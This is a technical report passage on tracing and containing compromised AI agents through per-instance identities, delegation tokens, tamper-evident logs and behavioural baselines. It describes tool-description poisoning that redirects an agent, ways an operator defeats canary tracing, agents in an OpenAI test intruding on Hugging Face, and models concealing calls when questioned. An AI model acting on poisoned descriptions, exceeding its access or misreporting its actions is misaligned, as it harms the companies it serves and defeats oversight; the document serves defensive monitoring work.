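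The connection emerged on July 20. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account with an outside company, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. It also reported that it had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account in its investigation. OpenAI concluded that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident, and said so publicly the next day.

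Investigators identified the source a week after the intrusion ended, by matching credentials, a server name and a storage account. None of these was an agent identifier, and each company held only part of the evidence. If OpenAI's agents had left fewer files behind, or OpenAI had not contacted Hugging Face about the credentials, the match might have taken much longer.

No attacker had redirected these agents, so they were not compromised in the sense used here. OpenAI attributes their behaviour to their attempts to solve the test. The case is still relevant because Hugging Face would have had the same evidence if somebody had hijacked them.

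OpenAI's report also describes a credential that many workloads in its research systems shared to reach an internal software service, until OpenAI removed it from new workloads in early July. When OpenAI later contained the incident, it stopped whole categories of work. It blocked the cybersecurity test on July 20, and by July 23 it had shut down all workloads that used the family of research models involved. Hundreds of agents took part, so this may have been the right decision even if OpenAI could have singled out each one. A company with one bad instance out of 50 would want to stop only that instance.

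### Tracing an agent through its model provider

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, use the Hugging Face case to argue for a standard way to connect a victim's evidence with the model provider's logs. The victim can see what the agent does but not who runs it, while the provider can link each session to a customer account but can't tell which session caused the damage. They propose that the victim, or an authority acting for the victim, plant a recognisable signal, called a canary, that will appear in the provider's logs.

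Suppose an unknown agent keeps contacting a company's support desk. The support desk, working with an authority such as a platform's abuse team, includes an unusual reference code in its next reply. The agent passes the reply to its model, so the code enters the model provider's log. The authority notes the time and asks each provider to search its logs for the code within a short period around then. A provider that finds the code can identify the session and account, then warn the customer, suspend the account or preserve evidence for an investigation. Because the providers do the searching, the authority sees no unrelated conversations. This method works even if nobody has issued the agent an identity in advance.

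This works well when the agent's operator isn't trying to avoid detection. In tests by Chocron and colleagues, a simple text search recovered every code they planted in conversations and in test servers' responses. Some codes on web pages were lost before they reached the model, because agents often shorten or summarise a page first. Still, the visible codes that survived best each came through in more than 60% of cases, even when a language model had extracted the page's content.

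A malicious operator can defeat the search by rewriting everything before the model reads it. To handle this, Chocron and colleagues use properties of the content that survive rewording, such as a caller's mood, the topic of a conversation or the purpose of a web page. Because a single property, such as an angry caller, appears in many sessions, the authority secretly picks several from a longer list and works them into the content. The provider runs a classifier over its sessions and reports those in which it finds at least a set number of the chosen properties.

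Chocron and colleagues tested the method on conversations, web pages and an agent that solves hacking challenges. In the results below, the authority planted five properties. The provider reported a match when it found three of them in a conversation, or four in the other two settings. In the targeted attack, the operator knew the full list of possible properties but not which five the authority had picked.

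| Setting | Marked sessions found | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking challenges | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Targeted rewriting worked best on conversations, where each property appears in only a few places. In a separate test with nine planted properties, it also removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers from messages, a serious loss for an agent that needs them. The detection rates for web pages and hacking challenges may be too high, because the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones and gave the classifier more text to use.

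The rate of wrong matches is a bigger practical problem. If 10,000 conversations are active during the search period, a rate of 1.5% produces about 150 wrong matches for every agent the authority is looking for. Planting nine properties and requiring six of them reduces the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 wrong matches, but the provider then finds only 79.0% of the marked conversations. One match is therefore not enough reason to suspend an account, and Chocron and colleagues accept that the result is a ranked list for people to review.

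The method also requires the authority to put content where the agent will read it, and the provider to keep logs and agree to search them. It doesn't work on an agent that runs on its operator's own copy of a model. Hugging Face could not rule out such a model in July. Even a search of OpenAI's customer logs might have found nothing, because the agents were running in an internal test.

For the invoice company, a canary could identify the session in which a redirected instance called its model. If all 50 instances share one account with the model provider, the account identifies only the company, so the company would need its own record of which instance ran that session.

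### Does detection require unique identities?

The usual argument for giving every instance a unique identity, that nobody can detect a compromised agent without one, is too broad. It holds for the pooled invoice count, where the attacker only makes more of a normal call. Other attacks change the call itself, which an analyst can notice even under a shared key.

When the poisoned description makes an agent send email to an attacker's address, the unfamiliar recipient is visible in a single log entry, whichever instance sent the message. Pooling even helps here, because the record covers 50 times as much normal activity, and an address that none of the 50 instances has used is more suspicious than one that is new to a single instance. A check on a single call could also have caught the unusual parameter in Microsoft's invoice scenario.

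A record of a whole session can reveal more. In the same scenario, an analyst could notice that a question about one supplier had led to a query for thirty invoices, even without knowing which instance ran the session. But the log has to group calls by session. A shared key doesn't identify the session, and MCP no longer has a session identifier, so the company would have to add its own.

Sessions are a poor substitute for unique identities when an attack is spread across many sessions. Suppose each instance at the invoice company starts a new session every 15 minutes. A normal session then averages 1 read, and each of the redirected instance's sessions averages 3, which is only 2 standard deviations above normal. Of the company's 200 sessions an hour, about 16 normal ones would contain 3 or more reads by chance, so the redirected instance's four sessions would not stand out. If the analyst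 knew that the four belonged to the same instance, their 8 extra reads would again put it 4 standard deviations above normal.

So the company needs an identity that lasts longer than a session to build up a history of each instance, though it doesn't have to be a formal one. If every instance runs on its own machine or in its own container (an isolated environment for one program), the company may be able to separate their reads by network address or container name. This takes little effort and is often good enough for counting. It becomes unreliable when instances share an address or a new instance reuses an old one's address, and it is weak evidence if the attacker can change the name.

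The company also needs separate identities to respond to an alert. If an analyst finds a suspicious email in the pooled log, they can't tell from the shared key which instance sent it or what else that instance did. Revoking the key would stop the attack but also shut down the 49 healthy instances. Leaving it in place would let the attacker continue while the company examines 50 instances one by one. If each instance had its own credential, the company could cut off one and leave the rest at work. It would still have to find any helpers that instance had started, which Reid and colleagues warn can keep running after the agent stops.

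However, unique identities alone are not enough to detect a compromised agent, because a redirected agent still authenticates correctly. If the invoice company replaced its shared key with 50 separate ones, the redirected instance would make its 8 extra reads under its own valid key, and the invoice system would accept them all. The company would learn of the attack only if it compared the number of reads under each key with the normal number.

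## Giving each running agent its own identity

The invoice company could replace its shared API key with 50 separate ones and count each instance's reads, but an API key is a weak form of identity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) points out in *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, that anyone who obtains a static key can use it, so the key doesn't prove who is calling. Companies also leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. And an investigator can't learn from a bare key which version of the agent was running, what started it or who asked for the work.

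### What the identity has to bind together

An identity that is useful after an incident links five facts about the caller.

| Fact | Example at the invoice company | What the company can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | Tracker 17, started at 09:02 | Separate its calls from those of the other 49 |
| Definition and version | Invoice tracker, version 12 | Find every copy with the same instructions and tools |
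| Machine | A particular container on host 4 | Isolate it, and notice if its credential appears elsewhere |
| Parent agent | None, or the agent that started it | Trace helpers back to the agent that created them |
| Principal | The company, or an analyst | Establish who authorised the work |

The first four normally stay the same while the instance runs. The principal may change between requests, because the same instance can track invoices for the company overnight and answer an analyst's question in the morning. It is therefore easier to put the principal in a separate credential that the agent obtains for each task.

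How much to tie to an agent's identity is still an open question. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether the identity should be fixed or last for a single task, and whether it should be tied to particular hardware or software. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a widely used sign-in standard, has separate fields for an agent's type, model, version, provider and instance.

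The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) recommends tying each agent's identity to verifiable facts, such as the signature of its current code and model, and checking them again at every critical operation. These checks would reveal whether someone had altered the agent's software, but not whether the agent had read a poisoned tool description.

### How a running agent gets a credential

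SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for giving cryptographic identities to workloads, meaning running programs of any kind. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) recommends it for companies' AI agents. SPIRE, the software that implements the standard, could handle instance 17 at the invoice company as follows.

1. The machine proves its own identity to the SPIRE server, for example with a signed statement from the cloud provider.
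2. Instance 17 starts and asks a SPIRE component on the same machine for an identity. It doesn't submit a name or a password. The component asks the operating system or container platform which program is calling, which container it runs in and which service account it uses. This check is called attestation.
3. SPIRE compares the answers with rules that the company's administrators have registered. If they match, the server signs a certificate that contains an identifier, such as `spiffe://invoices.example/tracker/17`, a public key and an expiry time. The matching private key stays on the machine.
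4. The instance connects to the invoice system using mutual TLS, a protocol in which each side presents a certificate and proves that it holds the private key by signing fresh data.
5. The invoice system checks the issuer's signature, the expiry time and the proof. It then decides whether this identifier may read invoices, and records the identifier with every call on the connection.

SPIRE replaces the certificate before it expires. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes a commercial system that uses the same approach, with credentials that last minutes. Oswal and Cadeddu stress that the receiver should take the caller's identity from the connection and ignore any name the agent's software writes into the request, because otherwise the agent could choose whom to act as.

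Several instances can share one SPIFFE identifier. Administrators often write one rule for all copies of a service, which would give all 50 instances the same identifier. Each copy would still hold its own key, but a log that recorded only the identifier wouldn't show which copy made a call. To avoid this, the company has to include something unique to each copy in the identifier, such as the container's ID. Even that fails if a single process runs several agents. The operating system treats them as one program, so the company has to trust the agent software to label which agent made each call.

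For services that accept only a static API key, the company can put a proxy (a relay program) between the agents and the service. The proxy checks each instance's certificate and adds the API key to each request, so the agents never hold the key. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, warns in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026) that a shared credential behind a proxy makes every agent look identical in the logs. The company would need the proxy's own log to tell the instances apart.

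Signing a certificate takes little computation, so even an agent that runs for five minutes can have its own. If the invoice company started a new agent for each of its 200 sessions an hour, it would issue 4,800 certificates a day, a small load for one server. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that the main obstacle is manual registration, because people will either skip it or hold up the work. Attestation removes that step for each new copy of an agent, though someone still has to write the rules. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* lists dormant credentials and identities left behind by decommissioned agents among the risks. Expiry helps here too, because a certificate that lasts ten minutes can't stay usable long after its agent is gone.

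The operational burdens are harder to avoid. Oswal and Cadeddu's design requires a helper program beside every workload and an authorisation check before every action. If the checking service fails, the agents have to stop. An outage at the certificate issuer would have a similar effect once the current certificates expired, and shorter lifetimes would leave less time to repair it. Oswal and Cadeddu sell such a system and give no measured results from a set of deployments, so a company would have to test these burdens on its own workload.

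Attackers can also steal credentials. An ordinary access token works for anyone who copies it, but a company can bind the token to a private key, so that a thief needs both. NIST recommends this, and in September 2026 it finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). Binding doesn't help if the attacker controls the machine, because they can use the private key without copying it. The issuer may also keep renewing the certificate, because the right program is still running in the right container.

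The theft of the issuer's signing key would be much worse, because the attacker could create a valid certificate for any instance. Investigators might then blame instance 18 for calls it never made. Companies can reduce the risk by keeping the signing key in hardware that doesn't export it. They can also keep a separate record of every certificate issued and compare it with the certificates that receivers see. A certificate that passes every check but is missing from the record is probably a forgery. An attacker who can operate the issuer itself may be able to falsify the record too, so a different team or system should hold it.

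### Naming the person as well as the agent

An agent can work for an analyst by borrowing the analyst's login, but its actions then look exactly like hers, and it can reach everything she can. A delegation token avoids this by naming both of them. The analyst, here called Maria, signs in and asks a question. The agent's software sends proof of her login to an authorisation server, together with its own credential. The server checks both and issues a token for the task. Under OAuth, the most common standard for granting access between services, the main part of the token might look like this:

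```
{
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://invoices.example/tracker/17" },
  "aud": "invoice-system",
  "scope": "read-invoices"
}
```

The `sub` field names the person, and the `act` (actor) field names the agent. The token is valid only at the invoice system and only for reading invoices. A full token also contains the issuer's name, an expiry time and a signature. Without the `act` field, the token would identify Maria but would not show the invoice system that an agent was involved.

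Thakker says an agent working for one person should be able to do only what both the agent and that person are allowed to do. The two names don't enforce this by themselves, so either the authorisation server has to limit the token or the invoice system has to check both sets of permissions. For overnight work, which no particular person has requested, Thakker would have the agent run under its own identity with permissions for that job.

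A narrow token can also stop some attacks. In Microsoft's reference scenario, a token that covered only the supplier the analyst asked about would have blocked the query for thirty invoices. NIST mentions Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth that can express limits this specific. But the analyst or software outside the model has to set the limit, because if the model writes its own permission request, an attacker can use the poisoned description to make it request more access.

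If instance 17 starts a helper, another exchange can produce a token with the helper in the `act` field and instance 17 nested inside it. Investigators can then follow the chain back to Maria. However, the OAuth standard forbids the receiver from using the earlier agents in the chain to decide what the helper may do. NIST points to another specification, Transaction Tokens, which is intended to carry the details of the original authorisation through the whole chain and narrow the permissions at each step.

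Delegation tokens raise a privacy problem, because every service that receives one learns who made the request. An outside service that checks suppliers could build a record of what Maria works on. The company can keep the list of real names to itself and give each outside service a different pseudonym for her, so that two services can't match their records. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) includes zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that could let an agent prove that an authorised employee made a request without revealing which one. With either measure, Maria's employer can still link requests to her name, which it needs to do to establish responsibility. Her privacy within the company depends on who may look up the names and how long the company keeps them.

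### What the standards and products identify

Most of the standards work focuses on distinguishing agents from people. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues (2025) argue that agents should stop acting as if they were the user and use explicit delegation instead. The OpenID Foundation (2026) describes the paper as a call to action, and it doesn't have the force of a standard. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that one of the Foundation's proposed consent methods, in which a person approves requests through a separate channel, could keep pace with autonomous agents.

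The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group called WIMSE on identity for workloads that span several systems. AIMS is a draft that individuals submitted to the group, as anyone may. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found it more comprehensive than other proposals because it covers an agent's whole lifecycle and credentials that carry two identities, but they also found that it left important security questions open. MCP won't fill the gap, because its designers deliberately left identity out of its scope.

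NIST's concept paper drew more than 600 responses, and on October 27, 2026, NIST published ten design tenets based partly on them. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets treat every agent as an accountable identity, separate from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet meet all ten. It plans a practice guide with tested examples, but NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the web page for the project, still lists the project as soliciting comments, with a draft project description to come. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that US agencies must now use for AI.)

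The 2026 Singapore Consensus lists traceable identity as one of ten principles for managing agents. It calls for unique identifiers, as well as credentials that have a limited scope and lifetime and that the agent can't pass on. But the stated purpose is to trace an action to the responsible agent or deployment, and an identifier shared by all 50 instances would be enough to trace a deployment. A Chinese standards committee has begun work on more explicit national standards, with one identifier for an agent package, roughly an agent definition, and another for an instance.

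Companies already sell identity systems for agents. IBM's product page, *Agentic AI Identity Management*, promises every agent a unique identity and instant revocation, but doesn't specify whether 50 copies of one agent would count as one agent or 50. Amazon Web Services' product documentation, *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, tells companies to contain an agent through its IAM role, a named set of permissions that a program takes on when it runs. Several instances of an agent can take on the same role.

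| Standard, proposal or product | Status | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Established standard | A workload, or an instance if each copy gets its own identifier |
| *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* | Proposal | An instance, with separate fields for type, model and version |
| South and colleagues | White paper | An agent as distinct from its user |
| AIMS draft at the IETF | Individual submission in April 2026 | An agent through its lifecycle |
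| NIST's ten tenets | Published; practice guide to come | An agent, traceable to whoever launched it |
| Singapore Consensus | Non-binding principle | An agent or a deployment |
| IBM | On sale | A registered agent |
| AWS | In its product documentation | A role, which instances may share |

A company that buys one of these products should therefore start two copies of the same agent and check whether the log shows two identifiers. It should also check whether it can block one copy without blocking the other.

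### Cutting off one instance

Suppose an alert points to instance 17. AWS recommends an automatic response that first saves the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations, then attaches a rule to the agent's role that denies every request, and finally signals dependent workflows to switch to a safe fallback. Saving the evidence first gives the attacker a little more time. This hardly matters when the agent is making 8 extra reads an hour, but a company whose agents make payments might prefer to block the agent first and lose some of the evidence.

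AWS warns against stopping the process without revoking its credentials, because the agent can then restart with the same identity and permissions. An attacker who has copied the credentials can keep using them even if the agent never restarts. But if the instances share one role, the rule will stop all 50, so the company needs a separate role for each instance or a rule narrow enough to match only one.

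If each instance has its own certificate, the company can tell the issuer not to renew the one for instance 17. The current certificate still works until it expires. If it has an hour left, the attacker can make about 8 more extra reads, and if it has five minutes left, probably one or none. Oswal and Cadeddu add a kill switch that their system checks before every action, so an instance loses access at its next call. This check has to be fast because every call by every healthy agent waits for it.

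The instance may have credentials other than its certificate, and the company has to revoke those too. A delegation token that the agent obtained earlier can remain valid after the issuer stops renewing the certificate, unless the receiver checks both. Thakker also warns about refresh tokens, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens and which may last much longer than the access tokens. If the old shared API key is still in a configuration file, the instance can go back to using it.

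Any helpers that instance 17 started have their own credentials, so the company has to block them separately. It can use the record of parent agents to find every helper whose chain leads back to instance 17, then revoke those helpers' credentials and stop them from starting others. Some may be doing harmless work, but the company can restore them later. AWS recommends requiring approval from more than one person to restore an agent.

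Unique identities also create a risk when software automatically replaces stopped programs, as it does at many companies. The replacement for instance 17 would have a new identifier, so a block on the old one would not apply to it. It would pass attestation, receive a valid certificate and then read the same poisoned tool description. The company should therefore pause automatic replacement when it cuts off an instance, and find out what redirected the agent before starting another copy.

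## What each log entry must contain

To find out what redirected instance 17, the company needs to know what the agent was working on and which text its model had read before each call. The extra reads use the correct tool with ordinary arguments, so the company can't explain them from a log that contains only times and tool names.

### One entry, field by field

Suppose instance 17 also uses a currency converter run by another company. At 01:50 one night, the converter's operator adds a hidden instruction to its tool description, which makes the agent read the unpaid invoices again before each conversion. At 02:14, the instance makes one of these extra reads. A full log entry for it would look like this:

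| Field | Value | What investigators can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 02:14:07 UTC, December 1 | Whether the read came before or after the description changed |
| Instance | Tracker 17 | Which of the 50 copies to stop |
| Version | Invoice tracker, version 12 | Whether the company had just changed the agent's own instructions |
| Principal | The company, for its overnight invoice job | Who authorised the work |
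| Session | Batch 412 | Which other calls belonged to the same piece of work |
| Parent call | The call that started batch 412 | Whether a schedule, a person or another agent started the work |
| Tool | `read_invoices` | What the agent did |
| Tool server | The internal invoice server's address | Which server received the call |
| Description hashes | `9be2…` for this tool, `41d7…` for the whole tool list | Which descriptions the model had read |
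| Arguments | Status: unpaid | Which data the agent asked for |
| Result | Success, 30 invoices | Whether the agent received the data |

Each of these values could come from a healthy agent. But if the hash of the whole tool list changed at 01:50 and the version number didn't, investigators can rule out a new release of the agent and look at the tool descriptions first.

The entry needs a hash of the whole list because nothing else in the entry records the converter, which caused the read. A hash of the `read_invoices` description alone would still match the approved one, because that description hasn't changed. The company should also store each version of the list once, since a hash shows that a text has changed but not what it now contains. It can then search for the same hash in other instances' entries to find those that have received the poisoned description but not yet acted on it.

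The hash has to be computed from the text that the agent's software gave the model. In the Model Context Protocol specification, a tool definition has no version number, and a server may offer different tools to callers with different permissions. A security scanner that requests the tool list with its own credentials may therefore receive a different list than instance 17 does. Instances may also reuse a list before requesting it again, for five minutes in the specification's example. During that time, one instance can have a tool's old description while another has the new one.

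A log entry should identify a server by more than its name, because MCP doesn't guarantee that server names are unique, and two servers may both offer a tool called `search`. The network address is a better identifier for a remote server. For a server the company runs itself, the log should include the package name and version.

The parent call matters most when an agent starts helpers, because the helpers' entries have their own instance identifiers. The parent call shows which step started another, but not which sentence in the context influenced the model.

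The logging software should write one record before it sends a call and add the result to that record when it arrives. If it writes the record only after the result arrives, an instance that crashes during a call leaves no record of that call.

### Who should write the record

The log should come from ordinary software that records calls as they happen. If investigators ask instance 17 what it did, the model will generate an answer that may omit the extra reads, give a false reason for them or conceal them on an attacker's instruction. The company can put the logging software in three places.

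| Logging point | What it can record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's software | The instance, session, user's request and tool descriptions, and every call it sends, including calls to tools on the same machine | Calls made elsewhere with a stolen credential, and what a server does with a call |
| A gateway between agents and tools | The calls, results and tool lists that pass through it, and the credential behind each call | The user's request, calls that take another route, and what a server does with a call |
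| The tool server | Every call that reaches it, whoever sent it, and the server's own actions | The agent's other calls, and anything a malicious operator leaves out |

Tool poisoning changes the model's requests but not the software that records them, so the agent's own log usually stays accurate. The log becomes less reliable if an attacker has altered that software or the agent can run commands on the machine that holds the log. Oswal and Cadeddu raise a similar objection to security checks inside the agent's process, because a single fault can affect both the agent and the check, and the same team can change both.

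A gateway avoids this problem and is probably the best place for the main record, if the company blocks every other route to its tools. It can take the instance's identity from the connection's certificate, but it still depends on the agent's software to send the session and the parent call.

Comparing the three logs can reveal more than reading any one alone. Suppose instance 17's software records 4 reads in an hour, while the gateway and the invoice system each record 12. Either the agent's software is leaving out 8 calls or someone else is sending them through the gateway with its credential. If the software and the gateway both record 4 and the invoice system records 12, someone is using the credential by another route. If all three record 12, the logging is working, and the company should look for the cause in what the model has read.

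Even this comparison would not have exposed postmark-mcp, because the attacker controlled the tool server.

### Detecting changes to the log

An attacker who can reach the log may delete the entries that matter. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format for agent logs that makes such deletions detectable.

AEBA is an individual draft, not a standard. Raza Sharif, of the company CyberSecAI, submitted it to the IETF in April 2026 as an Internet-Draft, a working document that lapses after at most six months. The second version, published on August 26, expires on February 27, 2027.

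Each AEBA event contains an identifier for the agent, an identifier for the system it runs on, the time, a sequence number, the details of the action and a hash of the agent's previous event. To sign the event, the software first builds a short string, which Sharif sets out in the April version:

`<time> <sequence number> <agent> <host> <hash of the whole event>`

It then signs this string with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone changes even one argument in the event, its hash changes and the signature no longer matches.

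Here are three events from instance 17, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

| Sequence number | Action | Hash of previous event | Hash of this event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Receive the changed tool list | `5e20` | `a41f` |
| 102 | Read invoices | `a41f` | `7c09` |
| 103 | Convert currency | `7c09` | `d3b8` |

If an attacker deletes event 102, the sequence jumps from 101 to 103. Event 103 also still refers to the deleted event's hash, `7c09`, but the event before it is now 101, whose hash is `a41f`. The attacker could renumber event 103 and change its reference to `a41f`, but its signature would then be invalid. To hide the deletion, the attacker would need the signing key and would have to rewrite every later event.

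The chain can't reveal an event that the software never wrote. It doesn't protect the latest events either, because an attacker who deletes event 103 and stops the instance leaves an intact chain that ends at 102. Short-lived agents make this worse because each new instance starts its own chain, and an attacker can delete a whole chain without creating a gap. The company can look for missing chains by comparing the log with its record of issued certificates. It can also have the gateway write a closing event when an instance shuts down, and investigate any chain that lacks one.

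Sharif allows either the agent or the system it runs on to sign events. In a blog post about the design, *AEBA*, the agent's own process observes and signs its behaviour. An attacker who controls that process could sign false events, so it is safer for the gateway to sign events with a key the agents can't reach.

Someone inside the company may still have access to both the log and the key. Oswal and Cadeddu, whose system also chains and signs its records, acknowledge that such a person could rewrite the history and sign it again. Anyone with an earlier copy of the log could detect the change, but copying only the latest hashes is enough. Sending one from each of the 50 instances to an independent system every five minutes would add up to 14,400 hashes a day, or less than half a megabyte.

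The method works best when every instance has its own identifier. If all 50 instances shared one, they would also share a sequence, and two that wrote events at the same moment could produce the same sequence number. AEBA doesn't explicitly require a separate identifier for each instance, so the company would have to choose to assign them.

AEBA's mandatory fields also leave out the principal, session, agent version, tool server, description hash and parent call in the entry for instance 17, although a company can add these to the details of an event. Cowper (2026) lists the agent version among the mandatory fields of a related draft on audit records, which was due to expire on September 29, 2026.

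AEBA recommends rejecting any event whose timestamp is more than 300 seconds off. After a ten-minute network failure, the company would lose legitimate records unless it had a separate procedure for accepting delayed events.

### What OpenTelemetry and MCP provide

OpenTelemetry is a more practical starting point than AEBA because some agents already support it. For example, the coding agent Claude Code can export its conversation ID, model and tool names in this format, according to the monitoring company Honeycomb's documentation.

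OpenTelemetry represents each operation as a span, which records when the operation started and ended and which operation caused it. OpenTelemetry's conventions also provide fields for the agent, the conversation, the tool and the call's arguments. When one agent hands work to another, Honeycomb recommends that the first agent record the handoff and that each agent use its own name.

The conventions leave some of the most useful evidence optional. OpenTelemetry makes recording the model's instructions and messages opt-in, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* does the same for tool definitions. A company could follow the conventions and have no copy of the tool description that redirected its agent. TinyFish also points out that the conventions identify the software that ran but not who authorised it to act. The invoice company would need to add its own fields for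 the principal, the instance and the hash of the tool list.

The company should also expect the fields to change. Greptime (2026) lists changes to the AI conventions in five consecutive releases, including one that replaced the field for the model's provider. TrueFoundry, an infrastructure company, describes the conventions as still in development. If a company upgrades its logging software without updating its monitor, a renamed field may look like a change in its agents' behaviour.

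The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification has no standard field for identifying the caller beyond the client's unverified name and version, so a server has to identify the agent instance and the principal from the caller's credential. The optional `traceparent` field can link a request to its parent call.

The company should give each tool call its own ID and keep it the same when the client repeats the request. Request IDs in the Model Context Protocol are a poor substitute, because the specification lets a client reuse an ID once it has received the response, and because one tool call can produce several requests. If a server needs the user to confirm a payment, for example, the client sends the call again with the answer and a new ID. A monitor that counted requests would record two payments instead of one.

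Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires HTTP requests to carry the method and tool name in their headers, so a gateway can count calls by tool without opening the message. It still has to open the message to record the arguments. The same document deprecates MCP's own logging feature and suggests OpenTelemetry instead. MCP recommends that clients log tool use for auditing, but it doesn't define what the log should contain.

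### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, companies that provide or use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period.

The Act requires logs that help identify risks and monitor the system's operation, but it lists the required contents only for certain biometric identification systems. It doesn't explicitly require a separate identifier for each running copy of an agent. The invoice tracker probably wouldn't count as high-risk in any case, though an agent that screens job applicants generally would.

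The Act, as adopted in 2024, set its rules to start on August 2, 2026, for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2027, for AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, at the latest. A company should confirm that the postponement is in force before relying on the later dates.

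### Storage and sensitive data

The invoice company's log would be small if it left out the full results. Its 50 instances normally make 4,800 reads a day. At 1 kilobyte each, the entries would take up about 1.8 gigabytes a year. Keeping every result, at 50 kilobytes each, would add another 88 gigabytes a year. Larger companies need more storage, and Sharif estimates that agents produce between ten and a thousand times as many events as human users.

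Keeping only a random sample of calls would save space but weaken detection. If the company kept 10%, the signal from instance 17's extra reads would fall from 4 standard deviations to about 1.3. It would be better to keep a short entry for every call and delete the full results sooner. A hash of each result takes little space and would let investigators check whether a copy from another system matches the original.

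Agents that repeat failed calls can also flood a log. Oswal and Cadeddu's system avoids this for actions it doesn't recognise by keeping one row for each type of action in an organisation, however often agents attempt it. This works for finding gaps in a company's rules, but a behavioural baseline needs at least a separate count for each agent instance.

Arguments and results are harder to handle because they may contain bank details, passwords or personal data. For unrecognised actions, Oswal and Cadeddu store only the names of the arguments, not their values. This protects the data, but an entry containing only the word "recipient" could not show that an agent had started to email an attacker.

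Sharif recommends hashed or tokenised identifiers where investigators only need to match records. The invoice company could replace each email address with a code computed using a secret key. The same address would always produce the same code, so an analyst could recognise a new recipient without reading the address. An ordinary hash would be weaker, because anyone who obtained the log could hash a list of likely addresses and look for matches. The company should record payments as amounts or ranges, because €2,500 and €2,501 would produce unrelated codes. Passwords and keys shouldn't enter the log.

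Personal data in a signed chain creates a further problem when someone has a legal right to have it erased, because, as Sharif accepts, erasing it may partly break the chain. The company can avoid this by keeping the data in a separate store and putting only the code in the signed event, with a different secret key for each person. Deleting a person's data and key then leaves the event and its signature unchanged.

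The log also preserves any text the attacker put in tool descriptions or results. If the company uses a language model to investigate an incident, that text could redirect the investigating model as well, so that model should have no tools that can change the log or send data outside the company.

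## Building a baseline and measuring departures from it

A log can show that instance 17 read the invoices 12 times in an hour, but the company needs a record of normal behaviour to see that this is unusual. The idea goes back to 1987, when the computer scientist Dorothy Denning proposed keeping a statistical profile of each user of a computer system and reporting activity that departed from it. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) applied the idea to programs. The researchers ran the mail program sendmail on 112 test messages and recorded which system calls (requests to the operating system) followed which others within a few steps. With a window of six calls, about 1,500 patterns covered its normal behaviour. During successful intrusions into sendmail, between 0.3% and 4.2% of the comparisons had no match in this record. A harmless forwarding loop,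 in which two accounts kept sending each other the same mail, produced 1.8%, a higher figure than one of the real attacks did, so the size of a departure did not show whether it was deliberate.

Forrest and colleagues expected their method to work for many programs because most program code is static, so system calls occur at fixed places in the code. An agent's model chooses each call at run time, and two uncompromised instances may do the same job in a different order. An agent's baseline therefore has to record how often each behaviour occurs as well as whether it has ever occurred.

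### What to measure

The invoice company could start with five features.

| Feature | Normal for one instance | A change worth investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Call rate | 4 reads an hour | 12 reads an hour |
| Mix of tools | Reads, currency conversions and summaries | A first call to a tool that opens files |
| Recipients | Three addresses in the finance team | An address outside the company |
| Data volume | About 50 kilobytes per result | A result ten times as large |
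| Order of calls | Read, convert, send | A second read before a conversion |

AEBA, the draft format for agent logs, also specifies a minimum baseline, which includes the rate of events, the mix of event types, the number of different tools, the cost of each task and the hours when the agent works. It also includes how concentrated payments are, measured for example with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the recipients' shares. If an agent divides 100 payments equally among ten suppliers, the index is 10 × 0.1², or 0.1. One extra payment to an attacker would only lower it to 0.098, so the company should also keep a list of known recipients. The baseline leaves out the order of calls, which Sharif handles with separate detection rules. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends adding measures of how the agent works, such as how many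 reasoning steps it takes and how often it passes a task to a person.

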